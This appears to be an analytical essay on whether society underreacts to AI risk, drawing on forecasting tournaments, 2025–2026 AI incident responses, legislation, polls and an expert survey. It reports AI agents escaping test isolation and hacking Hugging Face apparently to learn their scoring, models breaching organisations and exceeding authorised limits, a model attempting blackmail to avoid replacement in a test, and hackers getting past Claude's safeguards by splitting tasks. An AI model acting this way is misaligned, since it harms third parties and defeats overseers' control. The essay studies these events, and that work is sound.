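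Commenters on Schubert's essay objected to several of these examples. One pointed out that Malthus had said only what would happen if population grew without limit, so Adams had counted a conditional warning as a failed prediction. Another noted that Adams cited a shrinking deficit as evidence on debt, though the debt itself was still growing. The same commenter suspected that the list was mostly popular panics, which the media have obvious reasons to spread, and asked how many had been real impending disasters. If a danger was never real, its failure to arrive is not evidence of how people respond.

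The law also has counterexamples. A reader of Adams's blog mentioned the destruction of major fisheries and the loss of North America's chestnut trees. The reader added that such losses seem tolerable partly because the people judging them are survivors, or children who never knew what was there before. The law would predict very little if Adams could dismiss every such case by saying that it was not really a disaster or that people did not really see it coming.

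Schubert rejects the law because he was describing one forecasting error, which people could make even in a world with many disasters. Adams also concedes a good deal to him by limiting the law to slow, visible disasters, which by definition do not meet Schubert's first two conditions for failure. But people may still fail to prevent these disasters because they care more about something else, are in conflict, or face a problem that is too hard. Adams would need to show that they always overcome these obstacles.

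A representative sample of warnings would be better evidence than either man's list, but the discussion of climate change showed how hard one would be to compile. One commenter classed climate change as a disaster that happened despite warnings. Another twice asked whether the disaster had happened, and someone else cited dying coral reefs and the shrinking aquifers beneath the Great Plains. Unless researchers define "disaster" before they start, they could reach opposite results from the same sample.

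### Two camps of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid part of this problem, because the organisers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

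To find out why, the institute then ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025. The participants were eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" people, most of whom came through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

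Two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptical group's rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points.

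In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the disagreement to the camps' differing views on how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond.

The sceptics expected attention and safeguards to grow with the danger. One of them, whom the report calls James, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something harmful appears. Riley, a concerned participant, answered that governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. The sceptic Blake cited the year 2000 problem as an example of theorising with little connection to reality, but Schubert lists it as a disaster that people worked to prevent.

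Rosenberg and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap comes from each driver. The sceptics seem to have given society's response more weight as an explanation. Blake named it as his main disagreement with the other camp, while no concerned participant put policy responses first. Yet in a recorded call, Blake guessed that safeguards against dangerous AI would be "haphazard and partially effective", and he still put the risk at around one in a thousand. His opponent, Wesley, could not see how both could be true. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for the countless futures nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why people would be fine in nearly all of them. For this pair, agreeing about society's response would have left most of their gap in place.

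Society's response is also hard to separate from the other drivers. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (a median of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, which would give society about four more centuries to react. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason, compared with 4% among the concerned.

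### What the camps expected governments to do

On most of the policy questions, the concerned camp expected more government action than the sceptics did. If sleepwalk bias explained the camp's high estimates, its members should have expected less. The table gives median forecasts for events by 2030. The twelve policy ideas come from a list for the United States by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and include proposals for controlling and monitoring advanced AI.

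| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| At least four of the twelve ideas are being implemented | 65% | 15% |
| The US government has formally implemented at least five of the twelve | 36% | 50% |
| The US and China belong to a body that verifies AI safety standards | 25% | 15% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months takes place | 5% | 3% |
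| At least 15% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% |

One likely reason is that the concerned camp expected more alarming systems by 2030, which would give governments more to react to. Someone who expects little danger can expect little regulation without thinking society is careless. It is therefore hard to interpret a person's forecast of the response without knowing how much danger they expect.

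The answers to the two questions about Muehlhauser's ideas also show how unstable such forecasts are. Participants spent about ten minutes on the version that required four ideas and about an hour on the version that required five. The concerned camp's median was higher than the sceptics' on the four-idea version but lower on the five-idea version. The extra idea and stricter wording would explain why the concerned median fell, but not why the sceptical median more than tripled, since a stricter condition should be less likely to be met. Longer thought may have changed the sceptics' minds, but with eleven people in each camp, a few individuals can move a median a long way.

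The concerned camp had more doubts about what government action would achieve. Its median risk of catastrophe was 18% if the United States adopted five of the ideas and about 28% if it did not. The median was 21% with or without compulsory testing. An enforced pause made the largest difference of the three, with a median of 9% if it happened and about 22% if it did not. These participants thought people were fairly likely to act but doubted that most actions would remove much of the risk. Bensinger's pessimism is similar, since it rests on how hard the problem is.

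However, these differences do not measure the effect of the policies. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated each event as a clue to what the world would be like in 2030. A new law might make catastrophe less likely, but its passage might also mean that AI had become frightening enough to force legislators to act. The two could cancel out, so the unchanged 21% doesn't show that participants considered testing useless.

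The same ambiguity affected a question about escalating disasters, in which AI causes one event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and then a larger one within three years. When participants thought for ten minutes, the concerned camp's median risk rose to 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version it fell to 17%, below the 23% the camp gave if no such disasters occurred. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have expected such disasters to provoke an effective response, while others took them as proof that control was already failing. The disasters would raise the sceptics' median more than tenfold, to 1.3%, because they would show both that AI was more dangerous than the sceptics thought and that society had failed to react to the first event.

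### Forecasters who had left the response out

The study's most direct evidence for sleepwalk bias comes from concerned participants who lowered their estimates. Six did so during the project, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures made a slowdown seem more likely. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had begun to think harder about regulation and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

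That forecaster described the same error as Schubert. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some revised them substantially when policymakers merely began to pay attention. Those participants had probably not modelled society's response well, since they did not predict how they would react to it.

Still, these were three people out of eleven, and nobody knows whether their lower estimates were more accurate. The participant who moved to 18% thought it somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduce risk. Biden's executive order later in 2023 would have seemed to support that view, until Trump revoked the order in 2025. A forecaster who had ignored society's response until the spring of 2023 could easily have given it too much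 weight by the summer.

James, the sceptic who used the immune-system analogy, worried about what he called a "warning paradox". His estimate of the risk was low partly because AI safety researchers' estimates were high, and he expected their alarm to motivate the work that kept everyone safe. Their estimates might be high partly because people like him were relaxed. He found it interesting, and perhaps unwise, that he had more confidence in the researchers' progress than they did.

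### Scoring forecasts of AI policy

Most of the study's questions resolve around the end of 2030, so nobody can score the camps' forecasts yet. Barnett's forecast of American rules on deception has until 2035 to come true. Once the questions resolve, researchers could use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the United States requires testing before deployment by 2030, the concerned median of 80% will score 0.04 and the sceptical median of 10% will score 0.81. If it doesn't, they will score 0.64 and 0.01 respectively.

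The sceptics' forecast looks better so far, since Kapoor and Narayanan described a lack of concrete federal action in May 2026. If no testing requirement follows, the people most worried about AI will have overestimated the government's response, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias. They could still have underestimated the effect of what companies and the public did instead.

Some forecasts will be hard to score even in 2030. In a pair of conditional forecasts, such as 18% with a policy and 28% without it, researchers can check only the one whose condition comes true. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that nobody knows whether people are accurate at conditional forecasts. They discarded thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, as logically incoherent.

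Scoring can also penalise a useful warning. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares a forecast that changes its own outcome to a shot at a target that moves whenever someone fires. If Yardeni's 70% forecast frightened some companies into repairing their computers, it also worsened his score. A researcher who found many such bad scores might conclude that forecasters underestimate society's response, even though the forecasts caused part of that response.

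### Errors about the speed of AI

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Underestimating AI progress tends to make estimates of risk too low.

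The two errors also affect each other. Faster progress gives legislators and safety researchers less time, which makes Schubert's condition of speed more likely to hold. It can also produce striking demonstrations sooner, as GPT-4 did for the three participants who lowered their estimates. So forecasters' errors about the technology don't show whether they expected too much or too little from society.

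In a final example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks the gross risk from AI is 10% and that responses will avert 30% of it, leaving a residual risk of 7%. In fact the gross risk is 20% and responses will avert 65% of it, which also leaves 7%. The forecaster has underestimated both the danger and the response, and the two errors happen to cancel. If the forecaster then reads about sleepwalk bias and corrects only the averted share, the estimate falls to 3.5%, half the true figure.

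## How governments, firms and the public have responded to AI incidents so far

Since 2025, AI companies have had warning signs of both misuse and misalignment, so it is possible to compare how people reacted to each. The cases here show how quickly companies and governments acted, what they gave up, and whether anyone could have forced them to act. They can't show how often people ignore a warning, because every case made the news.

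### Warnings about misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. On 26 November a committee of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

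Companies took other measures against misuse before anyone had been hurt. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web by itself. OpenAI treated the agent as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, although the company had no definitive evidence of this. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added automatic monitoring to catch any that got through.

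In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level on its scale of cyber risk, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. When it began to release Astra in September, it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

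### Warnings about misaligned behaviour

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in an isolated test area, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

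The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

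On 20 September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access, which it used to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

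The table counts days from when the company identified the problem. The entries for cost and danger are judgements.

| Warning | Days to first action | Action | Cost to the company | Binding? | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Within 10 | Banned accounts, notified victims | Small | No | Misuse |
| Possible biological help from ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 0, at launch | Refusals and monitoring | Running costs, some frustrated users | Not at the time | Misuse |
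| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | 0, before general release | Limited access | Lost sales | No | Misuse |
| Hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra | 0 | Paused some work, later limited access | Delay, lost sales | Partly, under California law | Mainly misuse |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 0 to contain the agents, up to 29 to pause training | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run | Lost training time | No | Both |
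| Anthropic's three breaches | Up to 32 | Paused some tests and training | Several weeks of that work | No | Both |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet, September 2026 | 0 | 11-day pause, then training without internet access | Lost time, restricted training | No | Mainly misalignment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its limits in tests | Not public | Shelved the release | Lost sales of a new flagship | No | Misalignment |

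### How fast and how costly the responses were

In every case with a known date, the company acted within about a month of identifying the problem, whether the danger was misuse or misalignment. This is some evidence against the view that people will see a danger and do nothing.

The companies took longer to notice the incidents. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents, even though they made little effort to hide. At least three months passed between Anthropic's earliest breach and its disclosure. After July, OpenAI reviewed what its models had been doing, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Measuring response time from when a company discovers a problem makes the response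 look much quicker than it was for the organisations affected.

The costs are harder to compare. Limits on access reduce sales for as long as they last, while pauses in training are temporary. OpenAI's two announced pauses add up to about 25 days, and the August one covered only part of its training. But OpenAI also decided to keep blocking internet access during frontier training until it has adequate safeguards, which could cost it more than that pause did. The most expensive decision in the table was probably shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did in response to misaligned behaviour.

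Yudkowsky and Soares expected early alarms to make people take later ones less seriously. At OpenAI the opposite happened between July and September. The second incident, querying a chatbot, did far less harm than the first, breaking into another company, yet OpenAI paused more of its work after the second and did so at once. This was one company over ten weeks, and senators were already asking about the first incident, so it doesn't show how people will react to the tenth. But it is evidence against Hobbhahn's story in which everyone forgets an incident within a week.

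Even a fast response to an AI incident can come later than it should have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. Anthropic and OpenAI could have isolated their tests more carefully before any agent got out.

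### Voluntary promises and unfinished laws

Companies and governments also scaled back some of their responses to AI risk. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old commitment had covered both misuse and misalignment, so the change weakened the expected response to both.

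Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. Anyone who predicted its conduct from the February policy alone might have underestimated its response. But a company can reverse a voluntary pause as easily as it started one, and the policy shows that Anthropic expects competition to affect that decision.

President Trump has relied on voluntary measures too. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump has encouraged industry "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He refuses to slow development because he fears China would gain an advantage.

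Members of Congress quickly proposed responses to the Hugging Face break-in. By 23 July, three days after OpenAI identified its agents as responsible, House members had proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley called for companies to be liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

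Not every proposal followed an incident. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relayed a report that a bipartisan group of senators was drafting a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky doubted that developments of this sort would ever amount to a fire alarm, but this one seems to have prompted a few senators to act.

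Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe what some members have begun to prepare:

- More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.
- The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.
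- Trahan may have to proceed without the bill's Republican co-author, who has not agreed to her changes.

None of these proposals had passed by early December, and legislators still disagreed about which ideas to include in a final law. This pace is not unusual. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the 1989 oil spill in Prince William Sound. Trump could also veto a bill. Based on the majorities Lau and colleagues give, even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

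Other AI legislation has moved faster. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a bill that is partly about how data centres affect electricity bills. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China led members of both parties to seek tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. Such laws might slow AI development somewhat, but legislators are writing them to protect household budgets and keep chips from China.

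### Which dangers the existing rules cover

The European Union and some American states have gone further than Congress. Their rules for the most capable models cover both misuse and misalignment.

| Rules | Misuse | Misalignment | Incidents that developers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
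| California, since January 2026 | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction | Evading the control of a developer or user; serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's promises partly enforceable, although the company writes them and can change them.

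Two Illinois laws deal with more familiar harms. Since January 2026, one has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. The other, a 2025 law, prohibits companies from offering AI as a therapist.

California's definitions leave gaps. A catastrophe has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers have to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that hurts nobody would not count as a loss of control, though it might be reportable if the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against misuse by those in power. Developers send their incident reports to a state agency, which does not publish them.

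Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report, by mostly Chinese contributors with a co-leader from Cambridge, used public information up to the end of August. It ranks misuse and crime among today's most pressing concerns, and considers the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe "insufficiently understood". It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the ability to shut systems down.

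The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to December 2027 or later. The delay mostly affects ordinary harms rather than catastrophic ones, but it shows that governments can also respond to pressure by loosening or delaying rules they have already passed.

### What the public fears

In two surveys from September 2026, more Americans worried about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and an even larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others.

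These answers don't show which danger would draw the stronger response, since someone can worry more about misuse and still want strict controls on autonomous systems. Quinnipiac's question also doesn't distinguish misuse by terrorists from misuse by governments. In the same poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

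About eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A similar share wanted the government to protect workers. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

It is less clear how much these fears affect votes. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many voters feared losing control of AI and how many feared higher electricity bills. Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were worried about bills. Some of them may have had both fears, and fewer data centres would also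 mean less computing power for training new models.

In a poll, the share of Americans worried about misuse was 19 percentage points higher than the share worried about autonomous agents. Yet many of the proposals in Congress since July have concerned systems that escape control. A spectacular incident or a resignation from a leading laboratory may influence legislators more than that difference in public concern.

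### What large companies acknowledge

Most companies that use AI have never had an incident like OpenAI's. To find out whether they recognise the dangers at all, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900). They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, with or without describing a response.

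Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The risks that companies acknowledged were mostly the familiar ones:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
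| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Competition at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Power concentration | 0% |

Of the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the other 87 companies acknowledged misalignment. The developers could do more about it than almost anyone else, since they decide how to train the models.

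Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the severity ratings from their survey of experts and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Weapons and cyberattacks were an exception, since experts considered them severe and many companies mentioned them. Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks to which their own industry was vulnerable than harms that would mostly fall on others.

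OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing from the study because it covered only publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic write openly about misalignment, so the study's 15% (2 of 13) understates the share of leading developers that acknowledge it. Adding the two would raise the share to 27% (4 of 15), still far below the figure for discrimination.

The researchers also collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the summer's incidents, so the results are better as a baseline than as a measure of how companies reacted. Companies may manage risks they never mention. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was for.

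British companies mention AI risk in their annual reports far more often than they did in 2020, but few discuss it in detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 reports. Companies mentioned AI as a risk in 2.8% of reports in 2020 and 41.2% in 2025, with the steepest rise after the release of ChatGPT. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met Jaworski and Sutton's standard for substantive disclosure, which required the company to explain how the harm could happen and give concrete controls or targets.

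Competition was the leading category of AI risk in the 2025 reports, at 27.4%, followed by cybersecurity at 25.7%. Jaworski and Sutton had no separate category for misalignment. To check for missing themes, they let the model create its own labels for 100 passages, and found none outside their ten categories. Those passages therefore either expressed no worry about misalignment or included it in a broader concern about faulty technology.

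### Whether people reacted to the hacking or to the misalignment

Not all of the political response to these incidents should be counted as a response to misalignment, because the incidents were also cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without their developer's authorisation, and Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. A senator who supports a new law after such incidents may be afraid of machines that escape control, of more cyberattacks, or of both. At the hearing on 30 September, lawmakers asked how rogue agents would fuel future cyberattacks and how developers could be liable for them, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

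Cases that involved only hacking or only misalignment can help separate their effects on the response. The espionage campaign of 2025 involved real hacking, but Claude was working for people who had deceived it. Anthropic banned the accounts and did not announce a pause in training. After the Hugging Face break-in, which combined hacking with misaligned conduct, OpenAI paused some of its training and House members proposed a kill switch. Misalignment may therefore have made the response stronger. But two other differences could also explain it: AI systems had become more capable in the meantime, and the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. A company has more reason to fear a lawsuit when its own test caused the damage than when a customer broke its rules.

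OpenAI's later decisions are closer to a response to misalignment alone. It stopped training the September model, although the model had done little known damage, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it exceeded its limits in internal tests. However, OpenAI had just seen what agents could do with an internet connection, so it may have been trying to avoid another break-in.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a new class of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. It also reported that in an invented scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. That result did not stop the release and led mainly to further study and training. Both warnings came from tests, and nobody had been hurt. The blackmail scenario was artificial, which gave Anthropic a reason to take it less seriously.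 Even so, the contrast suggests that before 2026 misaligned behaviour drew a weaker response than possible misuse when no outsider had been harmed.

The measures people took show which danger they were addressing better than the incidents that prompted them. Blocking internet access during training keeps an unreleased model from acting on outside systems, but doesn't affect a criminal who uses a released one. Limiting access to Astra's hacking abilities hinders criminals, but doesn't restrain an unreleased model. A kill switch or a liability law could apply to either danger. By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken separate steps against each danger, while Congress has mostly proposed laws that would cover both.

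Legislators' motives matter for predicting what they will do next, though not for estimating residual risk if the law they pass reduces both risks. If they were mainly afraid of hacking, they might react much less to a misaligned system that quietly falsified safety research, because no data would be stolen and no company would report a break-in.

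## How far responses reduce each risk

A pause in training, a new law or a limit on access affects a ranking of AI risks only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can measure that effect directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The most detailed estimates come from Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They asked how likely a catastrophe was with and without further mitigation, so the answers can be used as rough estimates of the risk before and after a response.

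### The survey of 272 experts

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants answered again after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or had made at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Almost half worked at universities, and 4% at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

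Participants rated only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no further AI-specific mitigation, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

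A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, human rights or privacy. Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the probability of a catastrophe stayed above 10% for five of them and was at least 5% for all 24.

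| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is broader than power concentration.

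The figures with mitigation are whole numbers, so most of the averted shares could be off by three or four points. Saeri and colleagues report that misalignment fell by eight points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of about 17%. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from an article in the trade publication PPC Land. These two figures are less reliable, because the article wrongly gives the experts' most common top concern as fraud and scams, when it was weapons and cyberattacks.

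### What the panel implies about misuse and misalignment

In this panel, the residual risk from misalignment is 9%, below that from dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment, which stayed at 11%.

Mitigation changes the order of some risks. Environmental harm, misalignment and competitive dynamics started within about a point of one another but ended at 12%, 9% and 7%. Weapons and cyberattacks, the panel's main category of misuse, still rank above misalignment after mitigation because they started higher and the experts did not expect mitigation to be much less effective against them. The panel's figures imply that mitigation averts 43% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and 47% of the risk from misalignment, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

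Comparing only percentage points would hide this similarity. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by nine points and a 10% risk by four and a half. Saeri and colleagues found the largest falls among the risks with high starting figures, and they suggest one possible reason is that these risks had more room to fall. The experts might also have thought those risks easier to reduce, or known that people were already working on them. The survey can't separate these explanations, and comparing shares instead of points corrects only for the room to fall.

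The order of the starting figures is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. Different people also rated different risks: 125 participants claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. Specialists who worry unusually much about their own subject could push it up the ranking.

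Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the average is 14%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement. Some participants thought present AI systems cannot have goals of their own, while others thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". The 9% may therefore be an average of very low and fairly high estimates.

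The panel's estimates may be too high overall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. But if every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking and the share of each risk averted would stay the same. Only an error that affects some risks more than others would change them.

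### Assuming that people act

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigation scenario short because they feared that a more specific one, such as one giving a share of national income, would anchor the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One expert, commenting on misalignment, expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and from rules that force companies to improve their internal security. Another, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. A government that adopted only one of these measures could not expect the full reduction in risk that the experts estimated.

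The scenario also assumes that organisations and governments make an effort, whereas a forecast of residual risk has to estimate whether they will. The survey therefore mainly provides evidence about how much of a risk the action removes, which is the last of the three factors in the averted share. Estimating the other two, the chances that society notices the danger and acts on it, requires other evidence.

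Those chances could reverse the ranking. Let *q* be the chance that people carry out the mitigation the experts had in mind for weapons and cyberattacks, and *p* the chance that they do so for misalignment. The expected risks are then:

weapons and cyberattacks = 21% − 9*q* points

misalignment = 17% − 8*p* points

If people are equally likely to act against both risks, weapons and cyberattacks always remain the larger one. If people are certain to act against weapons and cyberattacks, that risk is 12%, and misalignment exceeds it whenever *p*, the chance that people act against misalignment, is below 62.5%. For example, if *p* is 30%, the risk from misalignment is 14.6%. Someone who thinks concealed misalignment will go unnoticed can therefore accept all the panel's figures and still rank misalignment first.

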